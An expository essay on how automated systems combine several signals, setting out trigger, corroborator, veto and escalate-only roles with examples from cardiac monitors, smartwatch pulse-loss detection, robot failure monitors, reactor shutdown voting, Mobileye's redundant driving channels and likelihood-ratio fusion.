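# Which signals may trigger action and which may only corroborate in AI decisions that draw on several sources

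## What it means to give a signal a role in a decision

Many automated decisions draw on several signals. A signal here is one measurement or verdict used in the decision, such as a sensor reading or the score from a program that monitors another program. Its source is the device or record it comes from, and one source can yield several signals. The system's builder must decide how the signals combine, and in particular which of them may trigger an action alone.

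A hospital heart monitor, for example, records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest, but a noisy trace can resemble a lethal rhythm. In *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value*, researchers programmed the monitors of a ten-bed intensive care unit with a stricter alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and dangerous rhythm. The alarm requires, among other conditions, a 30% fall in arterial blood pressure within 20 seconds, so the electrical trace alone cannot set it off.

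Google's Pixel Watch 3, which can telephone an ambulance when its wearer's heart stops, uses a longer chain of checks. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) describes the steps. A green light on the back of the watch tracks the pulse. If the pulse signal drops suddenly while the motion sensor registers stillness, a trained model estimates the probability that the pulse has stopped. The watch then turns on extra lights and detectors to search for a weak pulse. If they find none, it vibrates and shows a prompt, and later a second prompt with sound. A tap or a purposeful arm movement stops the process, and after 35 seconds without either, the watch places the call. In one study, the watch reached the prompts 16 times, and the wearer cleared them 15 times.

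### The five roles

The role of a signal is what the design permits it to do, whatever its value.

A *trigger* is a signal that may start an action alone. Whether a signal is a trigger depends on the system's design, not on the sensor. The watch's pulse check has no trigger, since no single reading is enough to place the call. A fall detector can be a trigger. The case report *Wearable saving lives* describes a patient whose smartwatch alerted emergency services after a collapse from cardiac arrest. The watch was not programmed to detect cardiac arrest, but its motion sensor registered a fall, which was enough to start the alert. In devices built to detect a lost pulse, the same kind of sensor usually only helps rule out false alarms from a moving wrist.

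A *corroborator* can strengthen a case that another signal has opened but cannot open one itself. The extra lights on the watch are corroborators, because they stay off until a case exists. Blood pressure has the same role in the tachycardia alarm.

A *veto* can block an action that other signals would start. The wearer's tap is a veto, and *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* suggests a similar cancel option for another wrist-worn detector. A veto differs from a corroborator in what happens when a device fails. An alarm that requires a fall in blood pressure won't sound in a real emergency if the pressure sensor gives no reading, whereas a watch with a broken cancel button will make the call even when no one needs it.

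An *escalate-only* signal can send a case for closer examination but cannot decide it. HIV testing works this way, as *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* explains. A highly sensitive test first picks out everyone who might carry the virus, and a highly specific test then confirms who does. The confirming test can be slower and more expensive because only some people go on to take it. The initial pulse drop on the watch works similarly, and using it this way saves battery because the extra lights come on only when there is something to check.

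An *excluded* signal is information that the designer withholds from the decider. For example, a fingerprint laboratory might keep a suspect's confession from the examiner who compares the prints. The confession may well be true, but knowing about it could lead the examiner to see a match that the prints do not support.

"Evidentiary role" describes all this but is not an established term in any one field. Neighbouring fields use other names for parts of the idea. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, complain that research on medical tests in sequence "lacks a common vocabulary". *E2A-Bench* (2026), which tests how AI models read stock charts, separates "standalone directional triggers" from descriptive signals such as volatility, which can help verify a claim about the chart but cannot by themselves justify a confident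 bet on the price. In work on faked images, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) supports keeping such distinctions because the signals often bear on different questions. A watermark can identify the service that made a picture, while a signed record authenticates its own statements but not the event in the picture. It would therefore make no sense to average the two as if they were repeated measurements of one fact.

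### False alarms, misses and base rates

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which the system acts, and the miss rate is the share of real events in which it fails to act. Moving a threshold usually lowers one rate and raises the other.

How high a false-alarm rate the users can bear depends on the base rate, meaning the share of all cases in which the event is real. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of real events that the system catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

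share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, how often an alarm is right depends mostly on *f*, because *f* applies to an enormous number of harmless cases. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* gives the example of a portable heart monitor. A heart beats about 100,000 times a day, so a false-alarm rate of 4.7% per beat means about 4,700 false alarms daily. With only the electrical signal, without a motion sensor, the figure is 14,000. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* reports a similar problem in hospitals, where 88.8% of the 12,671 arrhythmia alarms that researchers checked were false.

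This explains some design choices that otherwise look odd. In *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the Pixel Watch and found that it caught 67% of simulated pulse losses and made one unintended emergency call per 21.67 years of use. Missing about a third of pulse losses seems more reasonable for a life-saving device given how rarely any one wearer's heart stops and how many wearers' watches could make needless calls.

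Demirel, Akay and colleagues (2026), in *Smartwatch-based detection of loss of pulse*, report up to 97.1% accuracy for a different detector, with one false detection an hour. This result is not directly comparable with the Google figure, because Demirel and colleagues classified segments of signal a few seconds long, while the Google figure counts calls that got past every check and both prompts. Pulse loss also made up about 7% of their recordings, far more than in daily life. Still, a detector with a false detection every hour could not be a trigger for calling an ambulance, though it might work well as an escalate-only signal that switches on a better sensor.

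How disruptive the response is also matters. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated the false-alarm rate above which a failure monitor for a robot arm loses more time than it saves, assuming every alarm halts the robot and restarts the task. That rate is the odds of failure multiplied by the time saved by cutting a doomed attempt short, divided by the time lost to a needless restart. For the robots in their main tests, even an ideal detector that recognised every failure at once would need a false-alarm rate below 2.0–3.3% to save time overall. A less disruptive response, such as a second look, would leave room for a noisier signal.

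### "Any one suffices" and "all must agree"

The two simplest ways to combine signals are to act if any of them fires, which makes every signal a trigger, and to act only if all of them do, which makes none a trigger. Engineers call these rules OR and AND. Medical names for them include "believe the positive" for OR and "believe the negative" for AND (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025, *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*).

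Suppose two signals catch shares *d*₁ and *d*₂ of real events, and their errors are independent. "All" then catches *d*₁*d*₂ and "any" catches 1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂). The same formulas apply to false-alarm rates. Two detectors that each catch 80% of events with 10% false alarms will together catch 96% with 19% false alarms under "any", and 64% with 1% under "all". Böttcher and colleagues show that each single test's detection and false-alarm rates always lie between those of the two rules, so neither rule can improve on a single test in one rate without doing worse in the other. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, even if the errors are not independent, the false-alarm rate under "any" never exceeds the sum of the two single rates, and the detection rate under "all" never drops below the sum of the two single rates minus one. For the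 pair above, those limits are 20% and 60%. A vote that requires, say, two of three signals to fire falls between the two rules.

*REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot monitor with two parts. A detector judges from the camera image whether the robot's task is already going wrong. A predictor estimates whether the movement the robot is about to make will lead to failure. The paper tests both rules on 150 simulated runs of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. Half of the runs failed.

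| Rule | Failures caught (of 75) | False alarms (in 75 successful runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 45 | 14 |
| Predictor alone | 58 | 13 |
| All must agree | 41 | 6 |
| Any one suffices | 62 | 21 |

The "any" rule caught 21 more failures than "all" but raised 15 more false alarms. The tradeoff was much better with another robot model, π0, where "any" caught 51 of 60 failures and raised three false alarms in 90 successful runs, while "all" caught 38 and raised one. These counts come from a single training run at a single threshold setting, so the exact numbers carry little weight. The two parts are also not independent, because the predictor passes its forecast through the detector's own scoring layer. If their errors were independent, about two successful OpenVLA runs would have set off both parts, but six did.

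Liu and colleagues chose "any" over "all". "Any" warned earlier in all four of their simulated test settings, because "all" has to wait for the slower signal, and it scored higher on their main measure, which rewards early detection. However, that measure gives failed and successful runs equal weight, as though half of all runs failed. If the monitor kept its OpenVLA error rates on a robot that failed once in a hundred runs, about 3% of alarms under "any" and about 6% under "all" would be real, too few in either case to justify stopping the robot at every alarm.

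Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, chose the opposite rule. Their monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the robot's surroundings look unfamiliar and its planned movements are also highly uncertain. They argue that each sign is often harmless alone, because a robot can cope with some new situations and uncertainty also appears in successful runs. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the signals in the Liu monitor come from training on failures, whereas novelty and uncertainty are only loosely tied to failure. When Liu and colleagues ran FIPER on OpenVLA, it had somewhat better balanced accuracy than their own monitor (0.81 against 0.77). But FIPER's first alarm came, on average, 81% of the way through a failed run, against 33% for the Liu monitor, counting a missed failure as 100%.

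Sentinel, another robot monitor, uses the "any" rule. It pairs a fast check of whether the robot's successive movements are consistent with a slower AI model that watches the camera for progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that Sentinel catches 96% of failures with 14% false alarms. The difference in speed between the two parts is a reason to let each raise the alarm alone.

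### A rule with two thresholds

A rule that acts when any signal is high, or only when all of them are, treats every signal the same way. Assigning roles lets a rule treat them differently. For example, a system might act if signal A is very high, or if A is fairly high and signal C confirms it. Here A is a trigger because a high enough value of A is sufficient for action, while C is a corroborator because no value of C is sufficient on its own. Medicine has a similar rule, which Fanshawe and colleagues list as "believe the extreme", where only patients with an indeterminate first result take the second test.

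Some invented but plausible figures illustrate the rule. Suppose the event is real in 1% of cases. A is very high in 60% of real events and 0.1% of harmless cases. A is at least fairly high in 90% of real events and 5% of harmless cases. C fires in 80% of real events and 5% of harmless cases, independently of A.

The rule catches the 60% of events in which A is very high. In another 30%, A is only fairly high, and C confirms four fifths of those, which adds 24 points for a total of 84%. Calculated the same way, the false alarm rate is 0.1% plus 5% of the remaining 4.9%, or 0.345%. The rule and its alternatives compare as follows in 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 are real events.

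| Act if | Events caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is very high | 600 | 99 | 86% |
| A is at least fairly high | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| A is at least fairly high and C fires | 720 | 248 | 74% |
| A is very high, or A is fairly high and C fires | 840 | 342 | 71% |
| A is very high, or C fires | 920 | 5,044 | 15% |

Compared with waiting for A to be very high, letting C corroborate catches 240 more events and adds 243 false alarms. That would be well worth it if the event were a cardiac arrest and the response a prompt on a watch, but it might not be if the response made a robot restart its task. With the same readings from C, letting it trigger action alone, as in the last row, catches only another 80 events and adds about 4,700 false alarms.

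The result depends heavily on the assumption that C errs independently of A. Suppose a single fault or deception affects both signals, so that C fires in every harmless case where A is fairly high. False alarms then rise from 342 to 4,950, because C no longer filters out any of those cases.

In this example every rate was known in advance, which is rare. People can fix in advance what A and C may do. Alternatively, a model trained on past cases can weigh the two together by how much more probable each reading is in a real event than in a harmless case. A third option is to let the model do this weighing within limits that people set. The three positions differ on how far a designer should trust past data to decide what a signal may do, especially in situations the data do not cover.

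## The case for fixed roles

Before a plant starts running, the engineers who design its emergency shutdown system decide what each sensor may do. They don't let a trained model revise those decisions, mainly because the events they guard against almost never happen. A model learns how much weight to give a sensor from past real events, and most plants have had none. Some designers of self-driving cars make a related argument about how much test driving it takes to support a safety claim, and psychologists who study simple decision rules make another about small samples.

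### Voting in shutdown systems

A refinery has instruments that run the process and a separate safety instrumented system, whose only function is to shut the process down when a measurement passes a preset limit. Any one sensor can fail, so engineers install several for the same quantity and combine their outputs with a voting rule. Each sensor, with its own wiring and electronics, is a channel. An "M-of-N" rule shuts the process down when at least M of the N channels signal that the limit has been passed. A one-of-N rule requires only one channel to signal, and an N-of-N rule requires all of them.

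Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of signaling for a shutdown when nothing is wrong and a 1% chance of failing to signal in a real emergency, and that the channels fail independently. By the formulas for "any" and "all", a one-of-two system has a 1.99% chance of a needless shutdown and a 0.01% chance of a missed emergency, and a two-of-two system has the two rates reversed. A two-of-three system shuts down needlessly only when at least two channels signal falsely. The probability is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 for exactly two channels, plus 0.01³ for all three, or 0.0298%. The chance of a missed emergency is the same, because the system misses one only when at least two channels fail to signal.

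| Rule | Needless shutdowns | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 1% |
| One of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Two of four | 0.06% | 0.0004% |
| One of two, twice | 0.04% | 0.02% |

A two-of-three rule misses fewer emergencies and causes fewer needless shutdowns than a single channel, while "any" and "all" rules each improve only one of those rates. It still misses three times as many emergencies as one-of-two, so which rule is better depends on how bad a needless shutdown is.

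Moving from one-of-two to two-of-three cuts needless shutdowns by 1.96 percentage points and raises missed emergencies by about 0.02 points, a ratio of 99 to 1. If one period in a thousand contains a real emergency, one-of-two is the better choice only when a missed emergency costs about 99,000 times as much as a needless shutdown. That is quite possible for a small heater that anyone can switch back on. For a refinery that loses €1 million with each needless shutdown, a missed emergency would have to cost about €99 billion. One scale for grading such losses goes up to €50 million per shutdown. Needless shutdowns can also be dangerous, since stopping and restarting are the two riskiest phases in a process plant's life.

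Nuclear reactors commonly use a two-of-four rule. It has a very low miss rate, and technicians can take one channel out for testing and still have a two-of-three vote. Some General Electric reactors instead arrange four channels in two pairs. Either channel can trip its pair, but the reactor shuts down only if both pairs trip. The last row of the table shows this arrangement.

The vote applies to channels that measure the same quantity. When the channels measure different quantities, an abnormal result for any one quantity is usually enough to stop the reactor. A single pressure sensor therefore cannot trigger a shutdown, but if enough pressure sensors show high pressure, the reactor stops even if the coolant flow is normal. Designers also choose whether a failure in the system shuts the reactor down or leaves it running. In many reactors, electromagnets hold up the control rods, so a loss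 of power drops the rods and stops the reaction.

### Mobileye's two channels

Voting has spread to self-driving cars. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) describes a design in which three microcontrollers process readings from a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), and a fourth takes the majority. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a majority vote reduces both missed obstacles and emergency stops for nonexistent objects. In BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a similar vote can override a more comfortable driving system that fuses all the sensors. The car switches to a safe fallback path if it violates two or more safety constraints, each computed from a single sensor channel.

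Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance chips, has argued for separate channels at greatest length, mostly on the basis of what it takes to prove that a system is safe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets a target of less than one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Testing a single system to that standard would take more than a billion hours, which the paper compares to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

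They propose three subsystems that rely on different technologies and decide by majority vote whether the situation is dangerous. Let *p* be the chance per hour that one subsystem misses a danger, and suppose that two subsystems miss together at most *c* times as often as they would if their misses were independent. The vote misses a danger only if at least one of the three pairs of subsystems misses it, so its miss rate is at most 3*cp*². Counting false alarms as well doubles this bound to 6*cp*². If *c* is 1, the vote errs at most once in a billion hours when each subsystem makes each kind of mistake once in about 77,000 hours. Each subsystem therefore needs on the order of 100,000 hours of test data instead of a billion.

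The saving shrinks if the subsystems share causes of error. The hours of testing needed grow with the square root of *c*, so a *c* of 100 would mean ten times as much testing. A convincing test also has to last longer than these figures suggest, because a system that fails on average once in *N* hours has about a 37% chance of running for *N* hours without failing. This applies equally to a single fused system.

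Mobileye later turned the idea into a product design with two channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each builds its own full model of the surroundings, and the company ran a separate test fleet for each. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* puts the data needed at tens of thousands of hours, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that fuses its sensors first. This is the company's claim about its own product, and it comes without measured failure rates for either channel.

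Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, makes the same calculation. Two independent channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together once in 100 million hours. Weast calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but the paper's own figure for humans, one injury accident in 50,000 hours, implies 2,000 times. The paper is also not independent support, because Weast worked for Intel, which had bought Mobileye for $15 billion (The Register, *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California*, 2018).

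In conversation, Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, has accepted that the two failure rates do not simply multiply, but he still expects the result to be "much, much better", according to *MobilEye, an Intel*, an article on smartlab.news. The article questions even that, and presents the main advantage as one of software engineering, since two teams do not have to integrate their work closely.

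The argument also depends on a demanding target. In Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Shashua imagines 100,000 robotaxis that each drive five hours a day. If they were ten times safer than human drivers, the fleet would have an accident every day. If they were a thousand times safer, it would have one every quarter, which Shashua treats as the minimum. That is one failure in 50 million hours, which is far too rare to test for directly. But in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require only a failure rate "at least as good as human statistics" and the removal of unreasonable risks. At the human rate implied by Shashua's figures, one failure in 50,000 hours, a developer could test a single fused system directly with a few hundred thousand hours of driving, and much of the argument from data would no longer apply.

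### Which channel may brake alone

Suppose the cameras detect a pedestrian and the radar and lidar do not. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes the cameras as the "backbone" and the other channel as a backup, but those labels don't determine whether the car should brake. According to smartlab.news, Shashua's answer was "an OR gate", meaning that the car treats an obstacle as real if either channel detects it. Either channel can therefore trigger braking, even when the other detects nothing.

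Mobileye describes the chance of missing a critical object as the product of each channel's chance of missing it, but that holds only if either channel may trigger braking on its own.

Under an "either may brake" rule, the car brakes more often for objects that are not there. Weast considers this mainly a matter of comfort, as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that braking hard at high speed for no reason can be dangerous when another car is close behind. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025), Shashua also said in a talk that letting any of three sensors trigger braking triples the probability of unnecessary braking.

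Mobileye's more recent scheme, called Primary, Guardian, Fallback, does not let any sensor trigger braking alone. In the company's example, the camera is the Primary, the radar the Guardian and the lidar the Fallback. If the camera and radar agree on whether to brake, the car acts on their shared result. If they disagree, it acts on the lidar's. Mobileye points out that the outcome is always that of a two-of-three vote, because the lidar must agree with one of the other two.

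The reason for the new scheme is that many driving decisions aren't yes-or-no. Three systems asked where the lane runs may give three different answers, and then there is no majority. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, handle this case in three steps:

1. The Primary predicts where the lane is.
2. The Guardian judges whether that prediction is valid. It does not produce a prediction of its own.
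3. If the Guardian accepts the prediction, the car uses it. If not, the car uses the Fallback's prediction.

The Guardian can thus veto the Primary, but nothing checks the Fallback. Even so, a wrong result requires at least two failures: the Primary is wrong and the Guardian misses the error, the Primary and the Fallback are both wrong, or the Guardian rejects a correct Primary and the Fallback is wrong. If each part fails independently with probability *ε*, the probability of a wrong result is 3*ε*² − 2*ε*³, the same as for two-of-three voting. With *ε* at 1%, it is again 0.0298%.

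Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also explain why they don't train one network on all the sensors. They construct an artificial problem in which radar and lidar each give the right answer directly, with an error rate of *ε*. The camera's answer is equally reliable but has to be worked out from the product of three numbers, which makes it much harder to learn. Training a separate system for each sensor and taking a vote reduces the error to the order of *ε*². The error of a single network trained on all the sensors stays at about *ε* for a time of *T*/*ε*, where *T* is the time needed to learn the camera's part alone.

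The likely reason is that once the network has learned to use the easy sensors, it gets nearly every case right, and only the rare remaining mistakes push it to learn from the camera. With an error rate of one in a thousand, learning to use the camera would take about a thousand times as long. The problem is synthetic and was designed to have this property. It proves that joint training can fail to use a good sensor, but not that this happens with real driving data.

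### Fast-and-frugal trees

Voting gives every signal the same role, but a fast-and-frugal tree, a decision rule that psychologists have studied for its simplicity, gives each a different one. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. Every question except the last can settle the decision in only one direction, since the other answer leads to the next question. The last question settles it either way.

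The best-known example comes from a rural hospital in Michigan, where doctors sent about 90% of patients with severe chest pain to the coronary care unit, although only 25% of those admitted had a heart attack. In *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, Green and Mehr (1997) tried to improve these decisions with the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, a regression formula that turns seven facts about a patient into a probability. They gave the hospital's trainee doctors cards with the probability charts and withdrew the cards on alternate weeks.

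The trial failed in an unexpected way. The doctors began to use the unit better after the researchers had explained the instrument but before the trial put it to use. Perhaps they had learned which symptoms mattered and did not need the numbers, though they may also have taken more care because they knew that researchers were watching. Green and Mehr favoured a simple rule, and their tree has three questions:

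1. Does the heart trace show a change in the ST segment, the stretch just after the main spike of each beat? If yes, send the patient to the coronary care unit.
2. If not, is chest pain the patient's main complaint? If no, assign an ordinary bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any one of a few other signs, such as an earlier heart attack? If yes, send the patient to the unit. If no, assign an ordinary bed.

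A patient with an ST change goes to the unit at the first question, even if the main complaint is breathlessness, and no later answer can reverse that. Without the ST change, the same patient gets an ordinary bed at the second question, even with a history of heart attacks. If the main complaint were chest pain, that history would be enough for the unit. The ST change is therefore a trigger, while an earlier heart attack is a corroborator that counts only when the main complaint is chest pain. A regression would instead let several reassuring signs outweigh the ST change, or several mildly worrying ones make up for its absence.

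The direction of the exits determines how cautious the tree is. With three questions in a given order, there are four possible trees. If a "yes" to either of the first two questions sends the patient to the unit, the tree is the "any" rule. If a "no" to either of them sends the patient to an ordinary bed, it is the "all" rule. Green and Mehr's tree lies between these, as does the fourth, which requires an ST change and at least one of the other two findings to send the patient to the unit. A designer can choose among the four by asking which mistake is worse, without estimating weights.

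Among 89 patients, the tree sent a larger share of those who had heart attacks to the unit than either the doctors or the regression instrument did, and it kept false alarms comparatively low. At the hospital's own rates, 89 patients would include only about 20 heart attacks, so one more miss would lower the tree's detection rate by about five percentage points. A broader comparison across ten real data sets found that fast-and-frugal trees predicted outcomes about as well as regression and random forests, which combine the predictions of many larger decision trees. The researchers who ran that comparison had also written the software that built the fast-and-frugal trees.

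Simple trees can perform about as well as complex models when there are few cases, because a complex model has more weights to estimate and few cases give poor estimates. But in the ten-data-set comparison, an algorithm chose the trees' questions and exits from data, so the result is stronger evidence for giving signals simple, rigid roles than for letting experts choose those roles without data.

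### Audits, rare events and attacks

Fixed roles are also easier to inspect. After an accident, an investigator can see which channels signaled braking and whether the car followed the rule. Each channel may contain a trained network, but the rule for combining them is short enough to check completely. The car design in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) goes further by backing up its AI perception with a separate path that contains no AI, only rules with "predictable and verifiable algorithms".

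Engineers can also assign fixed roles without examples of the disaster. They can set a reactor's limits by calculating what its fuel and cooling system can withstand, and they can measure how often each channel fails by testing it in ordinary conditions. A model that learned the shutdown rule from experience would need a record of accidents, or a simulator accurate enough to replace one.

When roles are fixed, the designer can work out in advance how much harm an attacker could do by capturing a channel. In the two-of-three system with 1% error rates, an attacker who makes one channel call constantly for a shutdown turns the other two into a one-of-two system, with 1.99% needless shutdowns and 0.01% missed emergencies. An attacker who silences the channel turns them into a two-of-two system, with 0.01% needless shutdowns and 1.99% missed emergencies. The attacker would need to capture two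 channels to control the outcome, whereas in a one-of-two system an attacker with a single channel can shut the plant down at will.

A detector that switches between systems needs the same scrutiny. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a car that hands control to a trusted fallback module as soon as a detector flags the main module as faulty or compromised. This limits what an attacker gains from taking over the main module, but it makes the detector a trigger, so anyone who can set it off can force the car onto its fallback.

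### Objections and replies

Critics most often object that fixed roles throw information away, because a vote records only whether each reading has passed its limit. Suppose three independent sensors all read just below their limits, and each reading is four times as probable in a real emergency as in a harmless case. Together, the three readings are 64 times as probable in an emergency. If emergencies make up 1% of cases, the chance of a real one is about 39%, but the vote is still zero out of three.

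Defenders of fixed roles can reply that a designer can add finer roles without training a model, for instance by giving a signal two thresholds or by matching its role to the size of the response. In Automotive IQ's *Are We There Yet?*, Andy Whydell of the car-parts maker ZF TRW suggests that a single sensor might start light braking while the car waits for a second sensor to confirm. The car then gains time when the danger is real, and a false alarm does little harm. Finer roles recover some of the lost information, but somebody has to choose each added threshold, and with enough of them the designer starts to need the data that fixed roles were meant to make unnecessary.

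Equal votes do particularly badly when the channels differ in reliability. If one channel errs 1% of the time and the other two 20%, a two-of-three vote errs 4.3% of the time, more than four times as often as the best channel alone. Giving the best channel a stronger role works if the designer knows the error rates and they stay roughly the same, which is more plausible for pressure gauges in a plant than for cameras in changing weather.

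*The Safety Shell* (2023) reviews car designs in which a second perception system checks the main one and can force a switch to a fallback planner. These designs are sensitive to false alarms from the checker, and the fallback can do less than the main planner. Letting the checker share information with the main system reduces false alarms but risks entangling the development of the two, making them less independent and weakening the reason for having both.

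Fixed roles can also become outdated, because sensors age and a limit that suited one site or season may not suit another. Defenders reply that "fixed" means only that the system cannot change its own rules while it runs. Engineers can still revise the rules between versions, and they can calculate the effect of a new voting rule from the channels' known error rates, whereas a retrained network has to be tested again. Trained models also become outdated, often less visibly. But someone has to notice when a role no longer fits. Mobileye's braking rule went from requiring a majority of three channels in 2017 to accepting either of two, then back to a majority of three, although the basic arithmetic of false alarms under each rule was available from the start.

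## The case for learned fusion

A designer who keeps refining fixed roles, by adding thresholds and giving the better sensor a stronger role, is in effect ranking combinations of readings by how strongly they indicate a real event. Supporters of learned fusion would rather estimate that ranking from data. They can cite a 1933 theorem showing that, when the designer knows the statistics of the signals, one particular ranking gives the best possible rule, so no assignment of roles can beat it.

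### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

The theorem ranks readings by their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable they are if the event is real than if it is not. Let *x* be the full set of readings in one case, *P*₁(*x*) its probability in a real event and *P*₀(*x*) its probability in a harmless case. The ratio is

Λ(*x*) = *P*₁(*x*) / *P*₀(*x*).

Suppose the users can tolerate a false-alarm rate of at most *α*. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved that acting whenever Λ(*x*) exceeds a threshold *t* gives the highest possible detection rate, provided *t* is set so that the false-alarm rate is exactly *α*.

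Each set of readings on which the system acts adds *P*₁(*x*) to the detection rate and *P*₀(*x*) to the false-alarm rate. When the false-alarm rate has a fixed limit, the best plan is to start with the readings that have the highest Λ, because they add the most detection per unit of false alarms, and to stop when the limit is reached.

The proof is short. The threshold rule acts wherever *P*₁(*x*) − *tP*₀(*x*) is positive and never where it is negative, so no other rule can collect a larger total of that quantity. For a rule with detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, the total is *d* − *tf*. If a rival has rates *d*′ and *f*′, then *d* − *d*′ ≥ *t*(*f* − *f*′). Since *f* equals *α* and *f*′ is at most *α*, the right-hand side cannot be negative, and the rival cannot detect more. (With only a few yes-or-no signals, the system may have to toss a coin in borderline cases to reach a false-alarm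 rate of exactly *α*.)

Votes, fast-and-frugal trees and two-threshold rules are all alternatives in this sense, so they can at best match the likelihood-ratio rule. The base rate affects only the choice of threshold, not the ranking. If the base rate is *p* and a miss is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to act when Λ(*x*) exceeds (1 − *p*)/(*pc*).

### Scoring yes-or-no detectors

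Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out the best rule for detectors that each report only yes or no. If the detectors err independently, the joint likelihood ratio is the product of their separate ratios, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A detector with detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f* adds

- log(*d* / *f*) if it fires
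- log((1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*)) if it is silent.

Here 1 − *d* is the miss rate, and 1 − *f* is the share of harmless cases in which the detector does not fire. For any useful detector, firing raises the score and not firing lowers it. The system acts when the total passes a threshold.

For example, if detector A catches 90% of real events and detector C catches 80%, each with a 5% false alarm rate, then A adds 2.89 to the natural log-odds of a real event when it fires and subtracts 2.25 when it is silent. C adds 2.77 when it fires and subtracts 1.56 when it is silent.

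| Detectors firing | Score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 5.66 | 288 |
| A only | 1.33 | 3.8 |
| C only | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| Neither | −3.81 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 1, A can start an action alone and C cannot, so A is a trigger and C is at most a corroborator, although nobody assigned those roles. Weighting can therefore produce roles, and the two need not be alternatives. The roles also shift with the threshold, which depends on how much harm the errors cause. The options below assume that the event is real in 1% of cases.

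| Threshold | Resulting rule | Events caught | False-alarm rate | Best if one miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 to 5.66 | Both must fire | 72% | 0.25% | 0.3 to 26 false alarms |
| 0.52 to 1.33 | A must fire | 90% | 5% | 26 to 59 false alarms |
| −3.81 to 0.52 | Either suffices | 98% | 9.75% | 59 to about 4,500 false alarms |

In the middle row, C raises the score from 1.33 to 5.66, but the system would have acted anyway, so C matters only if a higher score brings a stronger response. C can change whether the system acts once A gives more than a yes or no. With the rates from the earlier two-threshold example, a very high reading from A adds 6.40 to the score and a fairly high one adds 1.81. If C doesn't fire, the totals are 4.84 and 0.25. If C fires, the total for the fairly high reading rises to 4.58. A threshold of 1 now exactly reproduces the hand-made rule, which is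 to act if A is very high, or if A is fairly high and C confirms it.

Voting is another special case of the weighted sum. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* that when independent detectors all have the same error rates, the sum reduces to counting how many fire. For three identical channels, a two-of-three vote may therefore be the best rule. The weights matter when the channels differ. In the earlier example, with one channel that errs 1% of the time and two that err 20%, the formula gives the good channel a weight of 4.60 and each of the others 1.39. At a threshold of zero, the two weak channels can't outvote the good one, and the error rate falls from 4.3% under the two-of-three vote to 1%.

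In *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987) examined how much a system gains from combining verdicts in this way. Two identical detectors do no better than one at the same false-alarm rate, because the best the pair can do is toss a coin whenever they disagree, which gives the error rates of a single detector. Three or more do better. Four detectors that each catch 95% of events with a 5% false-alarm rate can together catch 99.95% with a 1.4% rate. Had the four sent their raw measurements instead of verdicts, the system could have caught 99.98% with a 0.1% rate, assuming normally distributed noise. In this example, then, reducing the measurements to yes-or-no verdicts mainly adds false alarms.

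The rule is now used well beyond radar and communications. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016) uses it to combine detectors that look for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in newborns in intensive care. Other researchers have compared weighting with voting on heart monitors. Work from 2025 uses likelihood ratios to combine runtime monitors, which watch a system while it operates.

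### What training adds

When detectors are independent and their error rates are known, the Chair–Varshney rule can combine their decisions with simple arithmetic. Training a model becomes worthwhile when one fixed pair of error rates is too crude to describe each detector's behavior.

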